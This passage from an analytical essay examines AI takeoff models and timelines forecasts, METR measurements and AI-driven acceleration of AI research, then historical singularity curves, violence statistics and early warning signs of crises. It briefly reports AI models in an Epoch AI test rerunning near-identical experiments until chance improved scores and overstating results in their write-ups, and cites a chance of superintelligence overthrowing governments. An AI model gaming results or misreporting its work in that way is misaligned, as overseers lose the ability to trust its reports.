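Here S is the quality of the software and E is all the research done so far. The second equation means that better software does research faster. Together, the two equations give dE/dt = E^r. As in Kendiukhov's model, there is an endpoint only if r is above 1. If r is below 1, progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the last.

If r = 2, each doubling of the software needs 1.41 times as much research as the one before. But the AI researchers are now twice as productive, so the doubling takes only 71 percent as long. If r = 0.5, finding new ideas gets harder much faster. Each doubling needs four times as much research as the last, so it takes twice as long even though the researchers are twice as productive.

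The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes four months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 11 months | 13 months | 14 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 16 months | 25 months | 3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 20 months | 40 months | none |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 3.3 years | 18 years | none |
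| 0.5 | 2 | 10 years | 341 years | none |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. That takes two years if r is 1.2 and eighteen years if r is 0.7, so a modest error in r is enough to confuse an abrupt change with one that lasts most of a generation. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden use a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes every value of r in the table.

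The fixed stock of chips makes an explosion harder because researchers need chips to run experiments, and a million clever researchers sharing them may spend much of their time waiting. If doubling the number of researchers adds only half a doubling of useful research, r has to exceed 2 instead of 1 for an explosion to happen.

Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, ask what would happen if a million AI systems, each better than the best human researcher, all worked on improving AI. They find that both sides of the debate rely on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and call for experiments. One useful experiment would be to give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and compare their progress.

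### Forecasts from one year to several decades

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known forecast of an abrupt change. In its scenario, AI takes over all coding and then advances to superintelligence, both during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

Their dates have since moved in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. At 65 percent, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By April, progress in coding had been faster than they expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding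 from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The largest revision came in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

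They used several methods, and most of their dates for the superhuman researcher fall between February 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on data from one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. They got the February date by keeping only the runs of their own model that matched the latest evidence. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such evidence by November, so this forecast relies on the rarest runs of a model that had just predicted poorly.

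Davidson and Houlden also expect a short takeoff, but a less extreme one. They give about a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade, because the research effort AI can supply is growing hundreds of times faster than the number of human researchers. If the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times faster, leaders would have had little more than one day to resolve it instead of 13.

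The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the effects of AI on the economy and society to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting them. Each step has its own speed limit, and adoption can go no faster than people and organisations change their habits, rules and ways of working.

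The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel falls between these positions. He had been sceptical of short timelines, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he defended this view against his readers but agreed that current models are less useful because they learn poorly on the job.

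In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. They agreed that this difference matters less than it seems, since either probability would justify serious preparation. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but that doesn't imply a slow takeoff, because automation could arrive late and still be sudden.

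The table compares the lengths these forecasts imply.

| Forecast | What changes | Implied length |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Automated coding to superintelligence | within a year |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo | The same, at 65% of the pace | about a year and a half |
| Davidson and Houlden | More than three years of AI progress | under a year (60% chance) |
| Patel | Best AI researchers to best experts in every field | about two years |
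| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A century of technology | about a decade |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Economy and institutions | decades |

The first four rows describe AI itself and the last two describe its effects on the world, so a short AI takeoff is compatible with a long transition in the world.

### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces a widely used measure called the "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. To measure it, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on mostly software tasks and then gave AI models the same tasks. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Public models reach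 up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year, but this is still exponential growth, with no critical date. The doubling time has shortened from about seven months in METR's first analysis. Spending on chips and training also rose steeply over those years, so the shorter doubling time doesn't by itself show that AI is speeding up its own development.

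The growth rate appears more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, for instance where few people had tried a task or nobody had completed it. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but at the current pace the horizons grow by that much in only about four months.

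Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore required much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this distorts the earlier part of the trend more than the recent part.

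The writer Ramez Naam raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), where he compares projections from METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The projected length of tasks that AI can complete with an 80 percent success rate is 33 times longer than in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than in Google's. A constant gap of that size would delay the trend by only about a year and a half. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because the task length in OpenAI's data rose much more slowly from June to October than the projections did. If the gap keeps growing, AI's ability to do real work is improving at a slower rate than the chart projects.

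The types of task in the tests may explain part of the gap. AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where such checks are easy. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, a job that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not consider any of them useful.

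Strong test scores don't guarantee good office work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Time horizons measure what models can do, not whether they speed up research. To study whether they do, METR sent a small team into Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for eleven weeks. The team reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the main reason for the November revisions by Lifland and colleagues.

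METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and it guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. That index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included.

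Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

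With only a year of data, it is also hard to tell a single jump from lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from public models alone are consistent with a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The steeper trend is clear only when unreleased models are included.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

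A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An interview remark is weaker evidence than an index, but the two are compatible if AI has become important to the work without yet changing the overall rate of progress. The index measures the result of everything the company does, so more help from AI could also be offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

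None of this shows that AI can do research alone. Owen and Bye tested that directly for Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). They asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. Each model could use 3,000 hours of specialised chip time and had no internet access.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups overstated the results. Newer models that had probably seen the published method in training did better but still fell short of it, which suggests that carrying out an idea is also hard for them, not just coming up with one.

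The test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. But a second experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests miss such failures because they cover only narrow tasks with checkable answers.

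Anthropic's speed-up and these failures can both be real, because AI can double a laboratory's pace by writing code and running experiments while people choose the questions and catch the mistakes. The equations for an explosion describe research that no longer needs people. As long as progress depends on human judgement, the number of good human researchers limits how fast the loop can run.

### What the new evidence says about the loop

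Davidson (2026), who co-wrote Forethought's papers on the software explosion, discusses what METR's findings imply in *Updates from METR report*. He separates two conclusions that people often combine. He considers the evidence strong that AI will soon automate AI research, but finds only moderate support for the conclusion that progress will then keep accelerating.

He divides the loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more useful research, and more research produces better AI. If one doubling at the start of each link gives x, y and z doublings at its end, the loop accelerates when

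xyz > 1

With x at 1.5, y at 0.5 and z at 1.2, the product is 0.9 and progress fades. Raising y to 0.7 brings the product to 1.26, enough for an explosion. One low value can therefore stop the process even if the other two are high.

Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate improvement in AI recently added a great deal of labour. The third looks slightly stronger, but the second is uncertain. Anthropic's twofold speed-up came without faster growth in computing power, which rules out the view that a shortage of computing power cancels nearly all the benefit of extra labour. But the shortage could still become severe later, when far more AI researchers compete for the same chips. He concludes that it "still could go either way".

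Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, so ten years of progress would take three to five years.

### Fast research, slow institutions

A jump in AI research doesn't produce equally fast change elsewhere, because most projects include steps that AI can't shorten much. Suppose a new drug takes four years in the laboratory and six in clinical trials. AI that makes the laboratory work a hundred times faster cuts the total from ten years to just over six. Making that work a million times faster saves only another two weeks. Nearly all the remaining time is spent on the trials, whose length depends on how quickly the disease progresses, how many patients volunteer and what regulators require.

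Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors and retrained their workers, which took about forty years. Hospitals, courts and schools may need similar changes to benefit from AI, and making AI more intelligent doesn't automatically make people agree to them.

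This comparison is strongest for AI that works as a tool, since people must reorganise their work to use it. AI able to do any desk job could join an existing firm much as a new employee does, with far less reorganisation. It could also help plan the reorganisation, and firms that adopted it quickly would put pressure on the rest. This could shorten the forty years considerably, but building power stations and testing medicines on people would still take time.

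*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues, contrary to the usual view, that automation could be gradual in AI research and abrupt in other work. AI companies concentrate on automating their own research and have little reason to automate other jobs yet, except to raise money. AI researchers therefore experience automation as gradual, while people in other occupations notice little. Once further effort on AI research brings smaller returns, the companies could apply much more capable systems to other jobs, and workers there would face in a short time the changes that programmers had years to get used to. On this argument, the lack of visible change in most jobs today is weak evidence that the transition will be gradual, but the argument assumes that the finished systems would need little adaptation to each new job.

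Politics may also change faster than the economy. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes the arrival of a capability from its first physical effects and from a "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point could come before AI has transformed most industries. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development. Slow adoption of AI by hospitals and factories would do little to prevent such an overthrow.

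Mowshowitz also points out that recursive self-improvement has no exact starting moment, because people gradually stop taking part in the work of improving AI. So even a very fast takeoff might have no single date, although a historian could probably place it within a year or two.

### Does the historical date support the AI forecasts?

In *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity* (2025), Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev give a probability "close to one" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, will arrive in 2027–2029. They base this on the years coinciding with the evolutionary singularity, the critical date of the long historical curves. They then expect a "bifurcation" of 15 to 20 years, during which humanity could take one of several lasting paths, and they believe that close cooperation between people and AI will lead it onto a progressive one.

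The combination is unusual because a sudden technical breakthrough begins a transition that lasts until the 2040s. It resembles the separation between fast research and slow institutions, and it may well be right, but the coincidence of dates is poor evidence for it.

The two dates that match AI forecasts, 2027 and 2029, come from Korotayev's fits to Panov's list and the Modis–Kurzweil list. Other fits to similar data give dates from 2004 to beyond 2080. As a rough illustration, suppose a fitted date is equally likely to fall anywhere in an 80-year span, and any date within two years of 2027–2029 counts as a match. One fit then has about a 9 percent chance of matching by luck, and the chance that at least one of five independent fits matches is about 37 percent. AI forecasts also vary, which makes a chance match more likely.

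A match this easy to obtain can't bring the probability that AGI is about to arrive close to one. Erdil's 20 percent can serve as a starting point, though it refers to a more demanding event. Even if a match were certain when AGI was about to arrive, and had a 37 percent chance otherwise, finding one would raise the 20 percent only to about 40 percent. To reach 95 percent, the chance of a match when AGI wasn't about to arrive would have to be about one in eighty.

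The argument also lacks a mechanism that links the curve to AI. In *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, Korotayev argues that the historical acceleration is real, but that doesn't determine which technology will appear when the fitted curve reaches its end. World population followed a curve with nearly the same critical date and departed from it half a century before that date. Korotayev had earlier interpreted the date as a sign of a coming slowdown, so the same date has been used to support two different forecasts.

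If human-level AI arrives by 2029, the predicted date will have been correct, but AI progress will explain the timing better than the curve does. Someone who had never heard of Panov's list could have made the same forecast from METR's measurements and revised it when the measurements changed.

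## Reasoning about a period in which extrapolation fails

Forecasters can revise their AI forecasts every few months as long as the trends they measure continue. Once a growth law breaks, they can no longer use its past rates to tell how quickly anything will happen next. But some knowledge doesn't depend on rates. A doctor who can't predict when a fever will end may still know how such illnesses usually turn out, what the patient needs to recover, and which symptoms to watch for.

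Nazaretyan (2018), in *The Polyfurcation Century*, blames many failed social forecasts on extending trends from too short a stretch of the past and on studying one field at a time, such as energy or population. He adds that a forecast can affect whether it comes true, since expecting a war can help cause it and a timely warning can help people avoid it.

### Three kinds of outcome

Nazaretyan groups the possible outcomes of a crisis into three types, which he calls attractors. In mathematics, an attractor is a state or pattern that a system settles into. For example, a ball rolling over hilly ground comes to rest in one of a few valleys, and someone with a map can list the valleys without knowing the ball's speed.

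In a "simple" attractor, the system breaks down and loses complexity. In a "horizontal" one, the system stops developing and stays roughly where it is. In a "vertical" one, it becomes stable again at a higher level of complexity, usually after some of its parts have disappeared.

In *Technology, Psychology and Catastrophes*, Nazaretyan (2009) starts his account of past crises from a technology that outgrew the customs around it. The table gives four of the cases he describes.

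| Period | New power | Crisis | How people came through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the Old Stone Age | Traps, spear-throwers, bows | Loss of large animals, fighting between tribes | Farming, and tribute in place of extermination |
| Early Iron Age | Cheap iron weapons | Wars fought by whole male populations | New ethics, and war aims other than slaughter |
| Europe before industry | Better farming, later firearms | Deforestation, epidemics, religious wars | Peace of Westphalia, ideas of equal rights, industry |
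| Since 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Cold War confrontations | Test bans and mutual non-use, so far |

In the first case, each hunter-gatherer needed 10 to 20 square kilometres of land, so the planet could feed only a few million people. Nazaretyan blames hunters for the loss of up to 90 percent of large animals, although other researchers attribute more of the loss to climate. Human numbers in the middle latitudes then fell several-fold. Some tribes took up farming, a vertical outcome that eventually let the same land feed up to a thousand times as many people.

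His example of a collapse is much smaller. During the Vietnam War, a group of hunters in the Khmer mountains got American carbines. They killed off the game and then shot one another, and the survivors left the mountains.

For this century, Nazaretyan's simple attractor ends with an Earth as lifeless as the Moon. The decline could take anything from several days to millennia, so even someone who knew it was coming couldn't tell whether it would be a single event. In the horizontal outcome, people move most of their activity into virtual reality, which he expects to end in decline too, sooner or later. In the vertical outcome, intelligence spreads beyond Earth, perhaps in a combined human and machine form.

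A scheme that sorts outcomes by whether complexity falls, stays level or rises can hardly be wrong, because those are the only possibilities. But it is hard to apply during a crisis. In 1350, after the Black Death had killed about a third of Europe's people, an observer could reasonably have concluded that Europe was in permanent decline.

We also can't infer much about the odds from humanity's success in earlier crises. Suppose that each of six global crises had an even chance of destroying civilisation for good. Only one planet in 64 would get through all six, but everyone living there would know only of crises their civilisation had survived. Nazaretyan accepts this logic and assumes that the other outcomes happen elsewhere in the universe. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees put our civilisation's chance of surviving this century at 50 percent. Nazaretyan agreed at the time but later called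 the figure too optimistic.

### Restraint against power

To explain why some societies come through and others don't, Nazaretyan proposes a law of "techno-humanitarian balance". The more powerful a society's tools and weapons, the better it must restrain its own behaviour to survive. Nazaretyan (2014), in *The Educational Potential of Synergetrics*, writes this as

Si = f₁(R) / f₂(T)

Si is internal stability, a society's ability to avoid disasters of its own making. R is the quality of its cultural restraints, such as morals, law and customs, and T is its technological power, which must be greater than zero. He leaves the functions f₁ and f₂ open. In a second formula, external stability, the ability to withstand droughts, earthquakes or invaders, rises with T. Technology therefore protects a society from outside shocks but makes it more vulnerable to its own mistakes.

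How much restraint had to improve depends heavily on the choice of functions. Nazaretyan estimates that weapons became a million times more powerful in about a century, and roughly a million million times more powerful between the stone axe and the nuclear warhead. If stability is R divided by T, restraint had to improve a millionfold in that century to keep up. If f₂ is instead the base-10 logarithm of T, measured relative to the stone axe, it rose only from 6 to 12, so restraint had to double.

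The formula also leaves out time, which matters if restraint lags behind technology. Suppose restraint always matches the technology of 20 years earlier, roughly the time it takes to raise a generation. Restraint is then at 71 percent of the required level if technological power doubles every 40 years, 50 percent if it doubles every 20 years, and 6 percent if it doubles every 5 years. On these assumptions, the danger comes from the speed of change rather than the level of technology, and a society could restore the balance by slowing technology or by learning faster.

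Nobody has measured either term. Nazaretyan wanted to build R from the complexity of social organisation, the amount of information in a culture and the complexity of an average person's thinking. In 2009 he described the methods and both functions as still under consideration, and in 2014 his team was still working on them. A complex organisation can also build better weapons, so social complexity would raise T as well as R. Inferring good restraint from a society's survival would make the law true by definition.

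Nazaretyan's Chinese example shows how much room this leaves for judgement. He describes Confucian China as so well restrained that it nearly stagnated, because its inventions went into toys and household comforts instead of weapons or tools of production. But Chinese armies used gunpowder weapons well before European ones did.

### The evidence from violent deaths

If better weapons had come without better restraint, we would expect people to have killed each other at a rising rate. Nazaretyan tests this with a "Bloodshed Ratio", the number of killings in a period divided by the population. To calculate it for a century, he adds up deaths from war, political repression and everyday violence. He then divides the total by the sum of the world's population at the start, middle and end of the century, which he uses as a rough count of everyone who lived in it.

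He counts 100 to 120 million war deaths among 10.1 billion people for the twentieth century, and about 35 million among 3 billion for the nineteenth. He concludes that the share of people killed in war hasn't risen, but other figures he mentions give quite different results. He rejects the historian Eric Hobsbawm's count of 187 million for the twentieth century as biased. In his 2017 article, he cites Chinese historians who put the deaths from the Opium Wars and the Taiping rebellion alone at 60 to 100 million, far more than his earlier total for all nineteenth-century wars.

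| Century | Estimated deaths | Share of Nazaretyan's population total |
|---|---|---|
| 19th | 35 million | 1.2% |
| 19th | 60–100 million, two conflicts in China only | 2–3.3% |
| 20th | 100–120 million | 1–1.2% |
| 20th | 187 million | 1.9% |

The share fell by two-thirds or rose by more than half, depending on which rows we compare. Even the population total is uncertain. Common estimates for 1800, 1850 and 1900 add up to about 3.8 billion, which would lower the share in the first row to 0.9 percent, slightly below the twentieth century's.

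Nazaretyan relies more on comparisons between distant eras. He finds that the rate of violent death was many times higher in the Old Stone Age than in modern industrial societies, a gap too large for errors in the data to explain. Much of the gap comes from murder and infanticide within small groups. He also finds that killing increased for centuries at a time, from the arrival of iron weapons to about the sixth century BC and again in Europe from the twelfth to the seventeenth century. He treats these increases as crises that new restraints later resolved. This is reasonable for a long-term trend, but it makes the law difficult to refute, because any increase in killing can be counted as another crisis instead of as evidence against the law.

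Oka, Kissel and colleagues raise a statistical objection in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*. They agree that larger societies lose a smaller share of their people in war, but argue that population size explains this better than the type of society does. A village of 100 can lose ten people in one raid, while a country of 100 million would have to lose ten million to lose the same share. In a release from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Mark Golitko, one of the researchers, adds that the relative size of conflicts has changed little after allowing for population growth.

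Nazaretyan could reply that millions of people can live together in one country only because they restrain themselves. The study is also limited to wars, so it doesn't explain the decline in murder and infanticide. But it does mean a falling share of war deaths isn't, by itself, evidence of better restraint.

The recent figures are mixed as well. Nazaretyan calls 2000 to 2010 a record decade of non-violence, with about 500,000 violent deaths a year, or 7 to 8 per 100,000 people, but thought the situation worsened after 2011. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) counts 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, the most since 1946, and more than 255,000 deaths from organised violence. *UCDP* (Gunnarsson, 2026) reports about 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence, in which governments or armed groups kill civilians. This was the most since 1994, but deaths in fighting between non-state groups, such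 as drug cartels, were the lowest since 2013.

These counts exclude ordinary murder, so we can't compare them directly with Nazaretyan's 500,000. The UN estimated about 458,000 murders in 2021. Adding that number to the conflict deaths gives a rough rate of 8 to 9 per 100,000, somewhat higher than in his record decade but far below his estimates for the twentieth century.

A low average is also weak evidence about the risk of a very large war. If a nuclear war killed a billion people once a century, it would add an average of ten million deaths a year, more than ten times the current total, but none of those deaths would appear in the data before the war began.

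### What a survivor must be like

Panov works backwards from the outcome by asking what an extraterrestrial civilisation that we detect must have done to survive its own singularity. Our civilisation has been able to send signals into space for only a few decades, so we are unlikely to detect another one at the same brief stage. Any civilisation we do find has probably already passed through its singularity.

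He lists four requirements. The civilisation must have found ways to deter aggression, or it would have destroyed itself in conflicts over shrinking resources. It must limit material consumption and use resources efficiently. Its states and companies must put common interests ahead of their own, because the crises are global. Concern for the environment must have become something like a social instinct.

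Panov calls the whole change "humanisation" but warns against taking the word too literally, since laws and punishments could serve the same function as kindness. A harsh world government might therefore meet all four requirements. We can infer which functions a surviving society would need, but not whether we would want to live in it.

Panov says only that such civilisations, if they exist, must have changed quickly and deeply enough. He says nobody knows whether ours is doing so, and he does not predict that humanity will succeed. He also warns that induction can suggest hypotheses about the distant future but can't prove them.

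Even in this conditional form, the argument assumes that a civilisation without restraint almost never survives. To see how much depends on this, imagine 100 civilisations entering the crisis. Twenty develop restraint, and 18 of those survive. The table varies the survival chances of the other 80.

| Chance of surviving without restraint | Survivors without restraint | Share of all survivors with restraint |
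|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1 | 96% |
| 10% | 8 | 69% |
| 50% | 40 | 31% |

In the last row, most survivors were lucky or survived by other means. Cheap clean energy, for example, could make limits on consumption less important, and falling birth rates could relieve some of the pressure even if ecological awareness didn't grow. The case for deterring aggression is stronger, because more energy and better technology don't make a nuclear war less destructive.

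Panov sees early signs of the necessary change. Engineers sterilise spacecraft bound for Mars to protect any life there, and in 2003 NASA destroyed its Galileo probe in Jupiter's atmosphere so that it could not contaminate the moon Europa. These precautions show concern, but they took very little sacrifice compared with what meeting the four requirements would take. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, Panov's example of planetary cooperation, required more, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew.

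### Order without dates

A claim about which change must come first can be right even if every predicted date is wrong. The end of population growth is an example, because the order follows from arithmetic.

The number of people added each year is the growth rate multiplied by the population:

yearly increase = g × N

Whenever population growth ends smoothly, the growth rate, g, peaks first, then the yearly increase, then the population, N. When g peaks, it is briefly constant while N is still rising, so the yearly increase is also still rising and must peak later. N continues to rise until g falls to zero.

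World population has so far followed the order in which the growth rate peaks first, the annual increase second, and the total last. The growth rate peaked around 1970 at 2.1 percent, which added about 78 million people a year to a population of 3.7 billion. By 1990 the rate had fallen to about 1.7 percent, but the population had reached 5.3 billion, so the annual increase was larger, at about 90 million. Total population will still peak last even if the UN's date for that peak is wrong by thirty years in either direction.

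The gaps between the peaks also help distinguish a single event from a long transition. If population had followed von Foerster's hyperbola until a catastrophe suddenly ended it, all three peaks would have fallen on the same day. The first two were about twenty years apart, so by the 1990s people could tell that the transition was gradual, even though they didn't know when it would end.

The same reasoning applies to the abilities of AI systems. If their growth ends smoothly, the growth rate has to fall before progress levels off. The doubling time of METR's time horizons has been getting shorter, so on that measure the growth rate has not yet peaked.

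This method can't show how long each gap will be. It also works only if growth ends smoothly, and a war or a ban on large training runs could stop growth while its rate was still rising. A peak in the growth rate doesn't guarantee the later peaks, because the rate could recover, or it could approach zero without reaching it, as in Kapitza's model.

Panov makes a less certain claim about the order of events, based on causes instead of arithmetic. He argues that a civilisation must become stable on its home planet before it can expand into space, because during the few decades of crisis it can't build up enough resources for cheap, clean mass transport. He recalls that in the 1970s an American space planner expected a station for 25 to 100 people soon after 1985.

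A rough calculation supports Panov on emigration. The world's population grows by about 70 million a year, and removing that growth would take about 1,900 launches a day with 100 passengers on each ship. Even if the crisis came decades earlier or later than Panov expects, launches on that scale would be a long way off. But his broader claim depends on expansion requiring large amounts of material from Earth. If machines could build factories from material already in space, expansion could begin while society on Earth was still unstable.

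### Warning signs

Nazaretyan believes that people's mood changes before a crisis, while the economy still looks healthy. New power brings a feeling of invincibility, a taste for "small victorious wars" and simpler thinking about complicated problems. His best-known example is the cheering crowds in European capitals in August 1914, but many people in villages and working-class districts were anxious about the war. Testing the idea would also require counting the confident periods that no crisis followed.

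Ecologists and climate scientists look for a measurable sign of an approaching transition, called critical slowing down. A system in a stable state recovers from small disturbances. Before some transitions, the forces that restore it weaken, so each recovery takes longer. Similarly, if a bowl gradually flattens, a ball inside it takes longer to roll back after each push, and it moves further from the centre because the effects of several pushes add up.

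A simple model shows both effects:

next deviation = φ × present deviation + random shock

Here φ (phi) is the share of a disturbance that remains after one time step. As φ approaches 1, the system loses its ability to recover. In the table, the shocks always have a variance of 1.

| φ | Steps to recover halfway | Variance of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

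This pattern has appeared in experiments. In 2011 Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported on a Michigan lake to which they had slowly added predatory bass, leaving a nearby lake alone for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web in the altered lake finished changing. In 2012 Lei Dai and colleagues diluted laboratory yeast cultures more and more heavily, and the populations fluctuated more widely and more slowly as they neared collapse.

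Some evidence also comes from the past. Vasilis Dakos and colleagues found slowing before eight abrupt climate shifts in the distant past. Sean Downey and colleagues used radiocarbon dates to estimate the size of early farming populations in Europe. In seven of the nine regions, fluctuations grew larger and slower before the population collapsed. Of these tests, this is the closest to a crisis of civilisation, although radiocarbon dates measure population only indirectly.

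The method works only if the system loses stability gradually. An asteroid can strike a healthy ecosystem, and a large random shock can push a system into a new state before its recovery has slowed. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen found no early warning of the sudden warmings during the last ice age and concluded that chance fluctuations of this kind caused them. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues found rising variance before stock market crashes, but no slowing of recovery.

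Rising variance can also be a false alarm, because the shocks may have grown while the system stayed as stable as before. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings pointed out that researchers running historical tests usually choose cases they already know ended in collapse. Some of these systems collapsed by chance after drifting steadily in one direction, and this drift can look like slowing even if the system was never losing stability.

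False alarms matter most when real transitions are rare. Suppose a test detects eight out of ten transitions and gives a false alarm in a fifth of the decades without one. If ten decades out of 200 contain a transition, the test gives eight correct alarms and 38 false ones, so more than four out of five alarms are wrong.

The data on this century's transition as a whole are poorly suited to the method, which needs many measurements of a system that fluctuates around a stable state. World population and output have been growing for centuries, so the result would depend on how the analyst removed the trend. Panov's list has only 19 entries. The accelerating oscillations that Johansen and Sornette fitted to population are a different signal and don't measure recovery.

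Slower recovery may be easier to detect in smaller systems with frequent measurements, such as a fishery or an electricity grid. Such monitoring could give people time to respond to a gradual loss of stability, but it would not have helped with anything as sudden as the Cuban missile crisis.
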